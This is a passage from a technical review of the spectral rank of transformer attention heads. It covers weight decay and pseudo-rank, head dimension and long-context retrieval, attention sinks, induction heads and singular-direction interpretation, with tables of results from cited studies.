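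The paper describes the link between lower rank and better fine-tuning as a correlation, because decay also changes the model's internal representations and how closely it fits its training text. The 20-token runs show that a model can perform well with a much lower average QK pseudo-rank than default training produces, but they don't show how the reduction is spread over heads. If half the heads in a layer collapsed and the rest stayed full, the average would be about the same as if every head lost half its pseudo-rank.

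### Why the same decay gives different ranks

Both groups used AdamW and the same definition of pseudo-rank, so their disagreement about a decay of 0.1 must come from the models or the training settings. One large difference is the total amount of weight decay. Each step's decay multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. The sum of ηλ over a run determines what share of the random starting weights remains. The last column of the table is this report's estimate from the published settings.

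| Run with decay 0.1 | Tokens per step | Steps | Peak learning rate | Starting weights left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125-million-parameter model, the Pile | 97,000 | 103,000 | 0.001 | 0.4% |
| OLMo-2-1B, 20 tokens per parameter | 2.1 million | 14,300 | 0.0004 | 73% |
| OLMo-2-1B, 140 tokens per parameter | 2.1 million | 100,000 | 0.0004 | about 3% |

The short OLMo run still contains most of its random starting matrices, whose products have nearly full pseudo-rank. Raising its decay to 1.0 would leave only about 4% of them, and the QK rank does fall at that setting. The 140-token run also fits this explanation, since its attention ranks at a decay of 0.1 are generally lower than those of the 20-token run.

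The released OLMo-2-1B does not fit this explanation. It trained for about 144 times as long as the 20-token run, so almost nothing of its starting weights remains, yet both its products are nearly full rank. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* suggests that the learning-rate schedule matters. The 140-token runs held the learning rate constant for most of training, while the 20-token runs and the released model lowered it along a cosine curve. But the Pile models also used a cosine schedule and did lose rank at 0.1, so the schedule can't be the whole explanation either.

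Batch size may account for the rest. AdamW's effective penalty is proportional to the typical size of the gradient. If random variation between batches dominates the gradient, that size is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. The OLMo batches hold about 22 times as many tokens as the Pile batches, so for equally noisy text, a decay of 0.1 would be almost five times as strong in the Pile models. This would also apply to the released OLMo model if it used the same default batch size, and longer training would not remove the difference. No experiment has tested this, but training one small model at a decay of 0.1 with several batch sizes and both schedules would test it.

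The architectures also differ. The Pile models add position information to the token vectors, so their attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product, as the theory assumes. OLMo 2 normalizes its queries and keys, which breaks this assumption. Shrinking all of W_K there lowers the penalty without changing any score, so the theory does not predict the rank of QK. The Llama 2 design lacks this normalization and shows an even greater contrast between QK and OV, so normalization does not explain why QK is more sensitive.

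With rotary embeddings, which both larger designs use, only a rotation and rescaling within each plane leaves the scores unchanged, and this changes what decay favours. Let Q_p and K_p be the two columns of W_Q and W_K that belong to plane p. Choosing the best scale for each plane reduces the penalty to

λ Σ_p ‖Q_p‖ ‖K_p‖.

This penalty is linear in the strength of a whole plane, so it favours switching off entire planes, removing two directions at a time. OV has no rotation, so there the penalty still acts on single directions. Counting the inactive planes in the high-decay Llama models would show whether QK loses rank this way.

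### A theory of trained spectra

*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* explains why directions disappear but doesn't predict the full spectrum. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) predicts the full spectrum for a simplified layer with one head. The data come from a known attention matrix, which the layer has to learn. The layer uses the same matrix W for queries and keys, so the product WW^T has no negative eigenvalues and its singular values sum to exactly ‖W‖². Weight decay therefore penalizes the product's nuclear norm from the first step, without the query and key matrices first having to become balanced.

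In the limit of large dimensions, the theory gives exact formulas for the training error, the test error and the distribution of singular values. The predicted spectra can include a continuous bulk, a few isolated outliers above it, and a low-rank part. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* reports qualitative agreement with larger transformers. When the singular values of the true matrix follow a power law, the layer recovers the matrix's directions one after another, and the error also follows a power law. So the effective rank of a trained head may depend partly on how many of the increasingly weak directions it has learned so far, and not only on how many the task contains.

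The theory assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions, but token vectors do not. Tying the weights is also a stronger simplification than it seems. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) studies how such layers learn when each training example appears only once. A tied layer starts to align with the true matrix after on the order of d² log d examples. With separate query and key matrices, a fast process must first break a symmetry, or learning stalls at this scale. Real heads have separate matrices, so their spectra may differ from the tied prediction in ways that depend on how training began.

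### What a narrow head cannot compute

With weight decay, training determines which directions are lost, while reducing the head dimension sets a hard limit on the rank. If heads really left much of their rank unused, narrower heads should perform just as well.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved in 2020 that low rank limits, in principle, the attention patterns a head can produce, and called this a low-rank bottleneck. *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2025) summarizes the theorem this way: given suitable weights, a full-rank head can produce any attention pattern on any input, but a low-rank head cannot always do so. Bhojanapalli and colleagues recommended choosing the head dimension to suit the length of the text, and choosing the number of heads independently.

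A head with 64 dimensions cannot match every attention pattern on more than 65 tokens, even if the token vectors are all linearly independent. To produce a given pattern on N tokens, the scores must equal the logarithms of the attention weights, up to a constant for each row. For a typical pattern, no choice of constants brings the rank of this score matrix below N − 1, and a 64-dimensional head can only produce scores of rank 64 or less.

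Useful attention patterns, however, differ from typical ones. For example, 1,000 tokens can each attend most to themselves with a score matrix of rank 2, if their queries and keys are equally spaced around a circle and the score between two tokens is β times the cosine of the angle between them. But neighbouring tokens are then so close together that β must be about 50,000 for a token to give itself e times as much attention as it gives a neighbour. With random directions in 64 dimensions, β = 10 is enough for each token to give itself about 90% of its attention. Extra dimensions thus let a head distinguish many tokens with moderate scores, even when fewer dimensions would be enough in theory.

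The 2020 theorem is about the patterns of a single head, so it leaves open whether many narrow heads could replace a wide one. Amsel and colleagues answer this for a simple search task. The input is a set of points on the unit sphere in d dimensions and a query point y, and the output is the point nearest to y. Since

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 x·y,

the nearest point is the one with the largest dot product. One head solves the task for any number of points if its QK product is a large multiple of the identity matrix and its OV product is the identity.

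Narrow heads fail at this even with only two points to choose between. Let r be the rank of each head. If the squared error has to be below roughly 1/d, a layer needs more than

C × 2^(d − (r + 1) log₂(2d/r))

heads, where C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. For d = 768 and r = 64, the dimensions of GPT-2 small, the power of two is about 2^470. If a larger error ε is acceptable, the requirement falls to about (d/r)^(1/ε) heads. The bound also allows each head an OV product of full rank and any rule for computing attention from r coordinates of each point, so biases and rotary embeddings don't avoid it.

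The proof relies on symmetry. The correct answer depends equally on all d dimensions, but each head compares the points along only r of them. A random rank-one head picks the right point with probability above one half by only a margin of order 1/√d, and summing the outputs of such heads approximates the sharp choice poorly. For a more complicated target built from many searches, achieving even a constant error requires exponentially many heads or exponentially large weights.

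A second layer can help. Amsel and colleagues attach labels to two points, have on the order of d³/ε² rank-one heads vote between them, and use the next layer to look up the winner. Ordinary transformers don't have these labels, and Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no fixed model with narrow heads works for every number of points.

The experiments used complete transformers with feed-forward layers. In one task, with d = 64, the model had to find the farthest other point from each of 16 points. Models with a single attention layer learned this accurately only when they had a head of rank 64. The best model with rank-32 heads had five layers and many more parameters, but did no better than the weakest one-layer model with a rank-64 head. Models with fewer, wider heads also learned linear regression from examples in the prompt better than models with the same number of parameters but more,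 narrower heads.

These results disprove the general claim that many narrow heads can do whatever one wide head can, but they don't show that language models need full-rank heads. The proof uses points spread evenly over all d dimensions, while a text's token vectors vary mostly along far fewer. If a search in real text depended on only 50 directions, a 64-dimensional head could do it. Other tasks also depend on the total width of the layer. In work by Mahdavi and colleagues (2024), which Amsel and colleagues cite, the number of examples that attention can memorize depends on the number of heads multiplied by their rank.

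### Wider heads and long texts

Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, tested head dimension in language models with 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. One layer in four attends to the whole text, and the others only to the last 512 tokens. In the full-attention layers, the researchers raised the head dimension from 128 to 256 and 512 and reduced the number of heads in proportion, which kept the parameter count, computation and key-value cache size essentially the same.

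They trained each model on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on 8 billion more in sequences of 262,144. The table shows the training loss at the end of the first stage and the average score on RULER's long-text tasks after the second, across lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. The scores of the smaller models are means of three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Head dimension | Loss, 0.6B | RULER, 0.6B | Loss, 3B | RULER, 3B |
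|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.908 | 31.3 (7.8) | 1.705 | 35.9 |
| 256 | 1.908 | 35.5 (3.6) | 1.704 | 36.7 |
| 512 | 1.913 | 41.2 (5.9) | 1.700 | 50.9 |

The loss hardly changes with head dimension, but retrieval improves by 10 to 15 points. After instruction tuning, the 3B models also score about the same on eight short-text tasks, with averages of 49.7, 48.6 and 50.5. A head dimension of 128 would seem sufficient if judged only by loss or short tasks. Many of the compression results rely on perplexity, so they could miss a similar difference in retrieval.

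The evidence for the retrieval gain is suggestive but not conclusive. In the smaller models, the difference between head widths of 128 and 512 is less than two standard errors, and each 3B result comes from a single run. But the widest heads have the highest average at both model sizes and every text length.

Changing the number of heads together with their dimension also makes the cause harder to identify. Two more versions of the 0.6B model help, because they have different dimensions for QK and OV. They and the 256-dimensional model form a series with eight query heads in every full-attention layer.

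| QK dimension | OV dimension | RULER, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 512 | 31.3 (2.6) |
| 256 | 256 | 35.5 (3.6) |
| 512 | 128 | 37.8 (4.2) |

The first and last models have equal parameter counts, so the 6.5-point difference between them cannot come from size or from the number of heads. This suggests that QK is the product that limits retrieval. Widening OV to 512 while QK stays at 128 gives no gain over the ordinary 128-dimensional model. These findings don't conflict with the weight decay results, in which QK loses rank more easily than OV, because those models were not tested on long-text retrieval. Weight decay can also remove the directions that matter least, whereas a narrow head limits every function it might learn.

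Two details of the architecture may exaggerate the effect of head dimension. Rotary embeddings apply to only 64 dimensions of each full-attention head, and even the slowest pair of these dimensions completes a rotation in about 550 tokens. Over tens of thousands of tokens, the rotated dimensions are of little use for matching content at an unknown distance. That leaves 64 unrotated dimensions in the narrowest heads and 448 in the widest, a sevenfold difference, compared with a fourfold difference in total head dimension. Models with slower rotations might be less sensitive to head dimension.

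The models also normalize queries and keys. Before the trained gains are applied, this limits every score to √d_h, which is 11.3 for a head dimension of 128 and 22.6 for 512. In a context of 262,144 tokens, if all other tokens scored zero, a token with the maximum score would get only about 24% of the attention at a head dimension of 128, but 97% at 256. Training can raise the limit by increasing the gains, but narrow heads start out less able to concentrate attention. Tokui and colleagues found that attention is more spread out at 128 than at the larger dimensions but hardly differs between 256 and 512, so spread can't explain the advantage of 512 over 256.

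Retrieval heads attend to the requested passage while the model copies it out. After the second stage, the 0.6B models average 7.0 retrieval heads out of 96 at head dimension 128, 8.3 out of 48 at dimension 256, and 6.3 out of 24 at dimension 512. The number changes little with head dimension, so wider heads give each retrieval function more dimensions. Most retrieval heads in the models with wider heads were already present after the first stage.

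Another experiment froze W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O in every layer during the second stage and trained the rest of the model. Compared with the first-stage model with its attention scores scaled up for long texts, this changed the RULER score by −0.0, +4.0 and +7.4 points for head dimensions 128, 256 and 512. Training the attention matrices as well added about 2 points in each case. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the rest of the model learning to use the wider heads produced in the first stage.

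Tokui and colleagues did not measure the spectra of the QK products, so it is unclear how many of the 512 directions the retrieval heads use. If the retrieval heads had an energy rank above 128, narrow heads would have too few dimensions to do the same computation. A lower rank would suggest that width mainly makes retrieval easier to learn, and that truncation after training might preserve retrieval.

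### Limiting how much heads differ

Training can also restrict what is particular to each head while leaving the head's own rank limit alone. O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Key Value Attention*, give all heads in a layer a common key matrix and add a small correction for each:

W_K = W_shared + U B^T,

where U and B have r columns. Values work the same way, and each head keeps its own full query matrix. Because the shared matrix has no rank restriction, the QK product can still have rank d_h even when r is 8. The parameter r limits how far the heads' keys and values can differ from one another.

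Test loss falls steadily but only slightly as r grows in models with 128 million parameters, six heads per layer and a head dimension of 128, trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Keys and values | Test loss |
|---|---|
| One shared set for all heads | 2.929 |
| Shared set plus corrections of rank 8 | 2.908 |
| Separate set for each head, the standard design | 2.903 |
| Shared set plus corrections of rank 128 | 2.877 |

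Rank-8 corrections remove about four fifths of the gap between full sharing and the standard design. By this measure, heads in a small model need few key and value directions of their own. This agrees with the overlap between heads that layer-wide compression exploits.

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the further improvement at higher ranks to greater capacity, but the last two rows of the table contradict this. A rank-128 correction can turn the shared matrix into any matrix of the same size, so this version and the standard design can represent the same heads. Yet the rank-128 version's loss is 0.026 lower. That difference must come from how the extra factors affect training, and it is nearly as large as the improvement of 0.031 between rank 8 and rank 128. A fair test of capacity would keep the same number of factors at every rank, for example by training all models with 128 correction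 columns and fixing some at zero.

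## What heads of very low rank do

A head with only one or two working directions can do some jobs but not others, so we can use a low effective rank to predict what a head does if we work out how many directions each job requires. Researchers have run experiments on attention sinks in general, but not on the specific heads whose QK product has an effective rank close to one.

### The rank that each job requires

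A head needs no QK product to average all earlier tokens, because equal scores give equal attention weights. It needs a QK product of rank one to always attend to the first token. Suppose every token vector has an overlap of 1 with a direction u, and only the first token has any overlap with another direction v. If the product has u as its left direction and v as its right one, the first token gets the same score from every query and all other tokens get a score of zero. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a score of 11.5 sends 99% of the last token's attention to the first. The head always reads nearly the same vector, so it also needs only one OV direction.

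Trained models contain directions much like u and v. Gu, Pang and colleagues found in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) that the first token's key in LLaMA3-8B lies at a small angle to the queries of other tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that, after one particular layer, the first token's vector points in almost the same direction whatever the text.

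A head needs a few directions to attend to the previous token if the residual stream encodes position smoothly. Suppose the stream represents each position as a point on each of four circles, which repeat every 4, 32, 256 and 2,048 tokens. The QK product rotates each circle by one position, so the query at position i lines up with the key at i − 1. This takes two directions per circle, or eight in total. If each circle adds at most 20 to the score, the previous token gets about 99% of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens. Using only the slowest circle would take just two directions, but the scores would have to be impractically large, as with the circle of 1,000 tokens described earlier.

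With rotary embeddings, a head can attend by relative position using a single direction if it reads only a component that all token vectors share. Every token then has the same query q and key k before the rotation. The query-key product at distance D is a fixed rank-one matrix multiplied by the number q R_D k^T, and the choice of q and k determines the distance at which this number peaks.

A small language model gives some support for these low numbers. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a model with 114 million parameters in which each key has 16 rotated entries and 48 entries computed from a compressed summary of the token. The summary contains little information about position, yet three heads put 95% to 97% of their attention on the previous token in passages of 64 tokens. They probably find it using the rotated entries, which give them at most 16 directions.

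Matching a token with earlier copies of itself takes a higher rank. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) constructs a head that matches tokens exactly by giving every word in the vocabulary its own coordinate, so the match uses as many directions as there are words. A head with 64 directions cannot avoid giving small nonzero scores to mismatched tokens. The values in the table are original estimates, which assume that different tokens have random directions in the dimensions that the head compares, and that an exact match scores 20. The second column gives the share of attention that goes to a single match among 1,000 tokens. The third applies the same calculation to copying, where the OV product has to raise the right token's score above those of the rest of GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257.

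| Directions | Attention on the match | Probability of the copied token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 70% | 4% |
| 16 | 99% | 60% |
| 32 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

These numbers depend on the limit of 20. *Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) proves that rank two is enough for any number of tokens if scores can be arbitrarily large and precise. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) cites a proof that rank on the order of log N is enough for any sparse attention pattern on N tokens. But with scores of ordinary size, a head needs a dozen or more directions to match arbitrary tokens and about twice as many to copy them reliably.

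### Near-rank-1 heads and attention sinks

Qasim and colleagues inferred from the spectrum alone that near-rank-1 heads in layer 0 are linked to attention sinks. They did not remove these heads individually or report where the heads attend.

The paper cited for the link contains evidence against it. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, averaged the attention scores of Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences. In layers 0 and 1, tokens attended mostly to their recent neighbors. Strong attention to the first token appeared only in the layers above.

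This is expected from the architecture. In layer 0 of a model with rotary embeddings, a score depends only on the two token embeddings and the distance between them. Nothing marks the first token as first unless it is a special start token with its own embedding. Gu and colleagues found that sinks depend on a distinctive first token. When they fed Mistral-7B and two LLaMA models a text that repeated one token, which makes all the token vectors identical, the share of heads with a sink fell from over 90% to zero.

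All three models that Qasim and colleagues measured use rotary embeddings, so their rank-one heads in layer 0 could instead attend to tokens at a fixed short distance. This also requires only one direction, and this explanation better fits the local attention in Llama-2-7B. Plotting the attention weights of these few heads would show which explanation is correct.

A head with an energy rank of 1 can still match identical tokens. Suppose a head has 64 directions, with 90% of its energy in one and the rest spread evenly over the other 63. Each weak direction is about 4% as strong as the dominant one. If tokens vary equally in all directions, the dominant direction typically changes a score by one unit. But if the weak directions read the same features from both tokens, each adds a small positive amount to the score between two identical tokens, for a total of about 2.6 units.

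Most attention sinks occur in heads of ordinary rank. Gu and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average in 64-token texts. They found sinks in 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL, 92% in LLaMA2-7B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 99% in LLaMA3-8B. But near-rank-1 heads are rare, and Lee found that the median head in Mistral-7B has a 90% energy rank of about half its head dimension.

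A head can combine a sink with another job, so a head with a sink can still have ordinary rank. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained a single head to output zero for tokens on one side of a fixed plane and to reproduce all the others. The head learned to direct attention from the first group to a sink token whose value vector was close to zero, and its QK product developed one dominant singular value. To reproduce the remaining tokens, the head also has to match each one with itself, which takes many directions. Its spectrum should therefore have one strong direction on top of many weaker ones. Fesser and colleagues caution that a dominant singular value alone does not show that a head is doing nothing.

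In GPT-2, much of the sink does not come from the QK product. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced this part to the query-bias term described earlier, b_Q W_K^T x_j^T. This term is especially large for the first position because the first feed-forward layer turns that position's embedding into a vector with a few very large coordinates. They tested the explanation by changing one component at a time and measuring the average attention from tokens in the second half of a text to the first position.

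| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Query biases set to zero | 25% |
| Key weights zeroed at the three largest coordinates | 37% |
| Key weights zeroed at three random coordinates | 56% |
| First position's embedding replaced by the second's | 2% |

The query bias accounts for over half of the sink, and measuring the rank of W_Q W_K^T without biases misses this contribution. Ran-Milo and colleagues excluded the first three layers from their averages because sinks are weaker there, so sinks are also an unlikely explanation for the dominant QK directions in GPT-2's early layers. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* suggests that these directions might track syntax or position instead, but the post includes no ablations and notes that the spectrum cannot show which.

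Other evidence suggests that a sink needs very few key directions. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) set the largest coordinate of the sink tokens' keys to zero in models that process text, sound and video. Attention to those tokens fell sharply, and scores on two benchmarks dropped. The experiment shows that the sink's signal is narrow, but it doesn't give the rank of the heads that use it, because a coordinate of the key vector is not a singular direction of the weights.

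Training experiments might connect sinks and rank more directly. In small LLaMA-style models, Gu and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with a sink from 15% to 41%. Strong weight decay also lowers the pseudo-rank of QK products. Nobody seems to have checked whether the heads that acquire sinks are the ones that lose rank.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains token A followed by B, and A then appears again, the head raises the probability of B. This takes two heads in different layers. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes how the first, a previous-token head, attends from B to A by position and writes a remapped copy of A into the residual stream at B. When A appears again, the induction head attends to the position with this remapped copy and copies B to its output.

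The previous-token head and the induction head should therefore have different ranks. The previous-token head needs few QK directions but many OV directions, because its OV product has to carry the identity of any token. The induction head needs many directions in both products. A head with a low-rank QK product can thus still do complex work through its OV product, which measuring QK alone would miss.

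Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a replication in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The Redwood team found a previous-token head and an induction head in two-layer attention-only transformers. The previous-token head's OV product copied token information into a separate subspace, and the induction head's QK product linked that subspace back to the ordinary token embeddings.

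The team also replaced each head's attention scores with an idealized version and measured how much of the loss difference from removing the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, exact attention to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attention to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two consecutive tokens recovered another 10%, which leaves about a quarter unexplained. The idealized induction pattern needed attention to the first token, so these heads appear to combine matching with a sink.

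Larger models contain similar heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its method, path patching, replaces the signal one component sends to another and measures the effect on the answer. The paper identified two previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token. The published GPT-2 spectra are not labeled by head function, so the ranks of these six heads still need to be looked up.

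A measure published in November 2026 finds induction heads from the weights alone. Bento compares the QK product at distance D with the product at distance zero:

ρ = average over D of ‖W_Q (R_D − I) W_K^T‖² / ‖W_Q W_K^T‖²,

where D takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. If ρ is zero, the head's scores do not depend on distance at any of these values. Bento correlated ρ with an induction score that measures each head's behavior on repeated random sequences. The Spearman correlation compares two orderings, and −1 would mean that they are exactly reversed.

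| Model | Spearman correlation | Where the ten strongest induction heads lie |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

Rotary embeddings barely affect induction heads, which makes sense because an induction head has to find a match at any distance. A low ρ doesn't show that a head has low rank, though, because ρ measures how strongly the head's scores depend on the rotation, not how many directions the head uses. Suppose W_Q and W_K are the same matrix, with perpendicular columns of equal length for the rotating planes that the head uses and zeros for the rest. At a given distance, a plane that has turned by an angle θ contributes 2 − 2 cos θ, and the ratio is the average of these contributions over the planes in use. A head that uses only slow planes therefore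 has a ρ close to zero, whether it uses one plane (rank 2) or ten (rank 20).

Bento describes a low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction. A head that always attends to the first token should also have a low ρ, because it must do so from any distance. Effective rank might help distinguish such a head from an induction head, since the first needs only one direction and the second needs many. Heads that attend at a fixed distance should have a high ρ and could have a low rank. These predictions are untested, but testing them would require only ρ, the effective rank and an attention plot for each head.

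In *Through the Bottleneck*, all five detected induction heads are in layer 12 of 24. In each layer, the model computes every head's keys and values from a shared summary of 128 numbers, and S and colleagues suggest that this sharing forces induction heads into one layer. They acknowledge that the result comes from a single training run, with no matching standard model for comparison. The induction scores are modest, at 0.19 to 0.25, while the best previous-token heads score over 0.94 on the measure for previous-token heads.

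The study does not give the rank of the induction heads either. On average, 59 of 128 directions hold 99% of the energy of the matrix that produces the shared summary. All eight heads in a layer read from this matrix, so its rank measures how much information is available to them together. Each head then applies its own key and value matrices, and S and colleagues did not measure the resulting products.

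### Stored facts

Attention layers can also store facts. Wong studied this in single-layer models without feed-forward layers. Each fact has a subject, a predicate and an object, as in "Astrid born_in Singapore", and the model has to produce the object from the other two. A database of these facts is a three-dimensional array with a 1 for every true combination. The rank of this array is the smallest number of patterns that add up to it, where each pattern is a product of one list of weights for subjects, one for predicates and one for objects.

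The outputs of an attention layer for all subjects and predicates form an array of the same shape. Wong estimates that its rank is at least

d + (number of heads) × (OV dimension).

This is an estimate rather than a theorem, because it assumes that training keeps the contributions of different heads from overlapping. The estimate does not depend on the QK dimension. In one worked example, a rank-one QK matrix is enough for a head to help store six facts, because the OV product does the storing.

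Wong trained small layers to memorize databases, using 3,947 random layer-database pairings. Layers with a higher estimated rank memorized more. Layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 could memorize databases of rank 80 if the correct object only had to be the most likely, but if it needed a probability of at least 95%, they could memorize only databases of one to two times their own rank. Moving dimensions from QK to OV improved accuracy when the sum of the two was held constant.

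Wong's task demands much less of QK than long-text retrieval does, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that wider QK products help retrieval. In Wong's task, the final token can attend only to the subject and itself, so there is almost nothing to search. The models were also tiny, with token vectors of at most six dimensions. The result is good evidence that storing associations can depend mainly on OV rank, but not that language models could work as well with narrower queries and keys.

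### Whether low rank means specialized

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* interprets the lower participation ratios of larger models as a sign that their heads are more specialized. The requirements derived above count against this as a general rule, because induction and duplicate-token heads have narrow jobs that need many directions. The search task that Amsel and colleagues analyzed is an extreme case, since a single head can solve it with one simple rule, but only if the head has full rank.

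A low-rank head may be unused. Effective rank does not depend on a product's overall scale, so if weight decay had shrunk an unused QK product almost to zero, that product could still have an effective rank of one. Such a head would spread its attention evenly over all tokens, whereas a sink head needs one strong direction. Reporting the largest singular value along with the effective rank would help distinguish the two.

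A head can also be idle on some kinds of text and active on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) examined head 26 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. On Wikipedia text, the head attends to a sink, and setting its output to zero has little effect on the loss. On code from GitHub, it attends elsewhere, and setting its output to zero raises the loss considerably. The head's weights, and therefore its rank, are the same in both cases.

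A head that always attends to a sink may still do something useful. In the image model DINOv2-G, Fesser and colleagues found two groups of sinks. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so their heads add almost nothing. Sinks in deeper layers have value vectors of normal length, and their heads add nearly the same vector to every position. Setting the sink's value vector to zero changed the model's final image representations for the second group, but hardly changed them for the first.

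Sinks with negligible values still matter, because a head can attend to them with little effect on its output. When Fesser and colleagues blocked attention to them, the representations changed substantially. Xiao and colleagues found the same dependence in language models. With a cache of 1,024 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5.4 if the cache included the first four tokens and 5,158 if it held only recent ones. The meaning of the first four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.6.

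Removing a sink token therefore tests something different from removing a head. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) proposes a head-removal test that sets the outputs of all heads judged inactive to zero at once and measures benchmark performance. It identifies inactive heads by their value vectors and outputs as well as their attention weights. Applying this test to the near-rank-1 heads in layer 0, on both prose and code, would show whether they are idle. Replacing each head's output with its average would then show whether an active head contributes more than a constant vector.

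## Functions carried by single singular directions

A head can use most of its directions over all the text it reads and still need only two or three for a particular job. Apart from the division by √d_h, the attention score between tokens x_i and x_j is a sum over the singular directions of the QK product:

score_ij = Σ σ_k (x_i · u_k)(v_k · x_j),

where u_k and v_k are the left and right directions of channel k. If the attending token overlaps with only two left directions, two terms make up the whole score, however many directions the head has. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) points out that such sparse use also lets a head recognize more features than its rank, because features can correspond to combinations of directions. For example, 64 directions form 2,016 different pairs.

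Researchers test for this by keeping only a few directions to see whether a behavior remains, or by removing a few to see whether it disappears. The two tests can give different results. If three directions are each enough to pick out the right token, the behavior remains when only one of them is kept, but it also remains when any one of them is removed.

### Reading output directions as words

Multiplying the output direction v_k of an OV channel by the unembedding matrix gives each word a score for how much that direction promotes it, if later layers and the final normalization are ignored. The lowest-scoring words matter as much as the highest-scoring ones, because the sign of v_k is arbitrary: flipping the signs of both u_k and v_k leaves the channel unchanged.

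Millidge and Black applied this method to GPT-2 in 2022 and found that many directions gave lists of words with a common theme. Heads in early layers more often gave punctuation or lists without a clear theme. Removing a direction mainly affected words related to its list, but the model's output was hard to change because many layers do similar work. The strongest direction was often harder to interpret than the rest. Brown found the same in VGG-16, an image classifier, where the strongest direction tended to respond to a fur-like texture common to many classes.

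Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, used the word lists to study heads that help a model recall a fact when the prompt contradicts it. One prompt contains the statement that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, followed by a question about what the language is. In Pythia-6.9B, head 18 of layer 20 favors the true answer in questions about places and languages, and its word lists cover the same topics. Head 7 of layer 21 matters mainly in questions about organizations, but its lists are about food, clothing and hobbies.

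Campregher and colleagues checked their attention experiments on GPT-2 against randomly chosen heads, but did not compare the word lists with those of random directions. That comparison matters because every direction has a list of top words. If GPT-2's 50,257 token vectors pointed in random directions, the closest one to an arbitrary direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it, by this report's estimate, and would account for only 2% of the direction's squared length. Real token vectors also cluster by meaning, so even a random direction may produce a list that seems to have a theme.

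*From Weights to Concepts* measures how much of a direction its description captures. The study covers the last four layers of a CLIP image model, where each head has 64 directions. Because CLIP places images and text in a shared space, the researchers can compare each OV output direction with phrases from a dictionary of everyday concepts. Listing the closest phrases gives coherent descriptions, but they reconstruct the direction poorly, and adding more phrases hardly helps. For example, a direction for "a red apple" might be described only as "apple". The study therefore approximates each direction as a weighted sum of a few phrases, adding one at a time. Each new phrase has to capture part of the direction that the earlier ones miss, while still resembling them.

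The method describes one direction as "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another as "two girls", "doublepack" and "two combatants". These lists are coherent partly because the method rewards similar phrases. The model's behavior provides better evidence, since replacing the last layer's directions with their reconstructions hardly changes classification accuracy. The researchers also removed directions described as backgrounds and tested the model on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds.

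| Removed from CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| The same number of random directions | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads related to backgrounds | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Directions related to backgrounds | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random control shows that the descriptions identify directions that matter for this task. However, removing whole heads gives most of the same improvement, so the result is stronger evidence for specialized heads than for specialized directions within them. In three other classification tasks, rescaling directions according to their descriptions raised accuracy by at most one point.

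### Masks over directions in GPT-2

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, searched for the directions that GPT-2 small needs for a given task. They appended a constant 1 to each token vector to include the biases in the QK and OV products, which raises the rank limit of OV from 64 to 65. They decomposed both products, along with the feed-forward matrices, and gave each direction a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its singular value. With the model's weights frozen, they trained the masks to minimize

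KL(original predictions, masked predictions) + λ Σ m,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term pushes masks towards zero. A direction counts as kept if its mask ends above 0.01.

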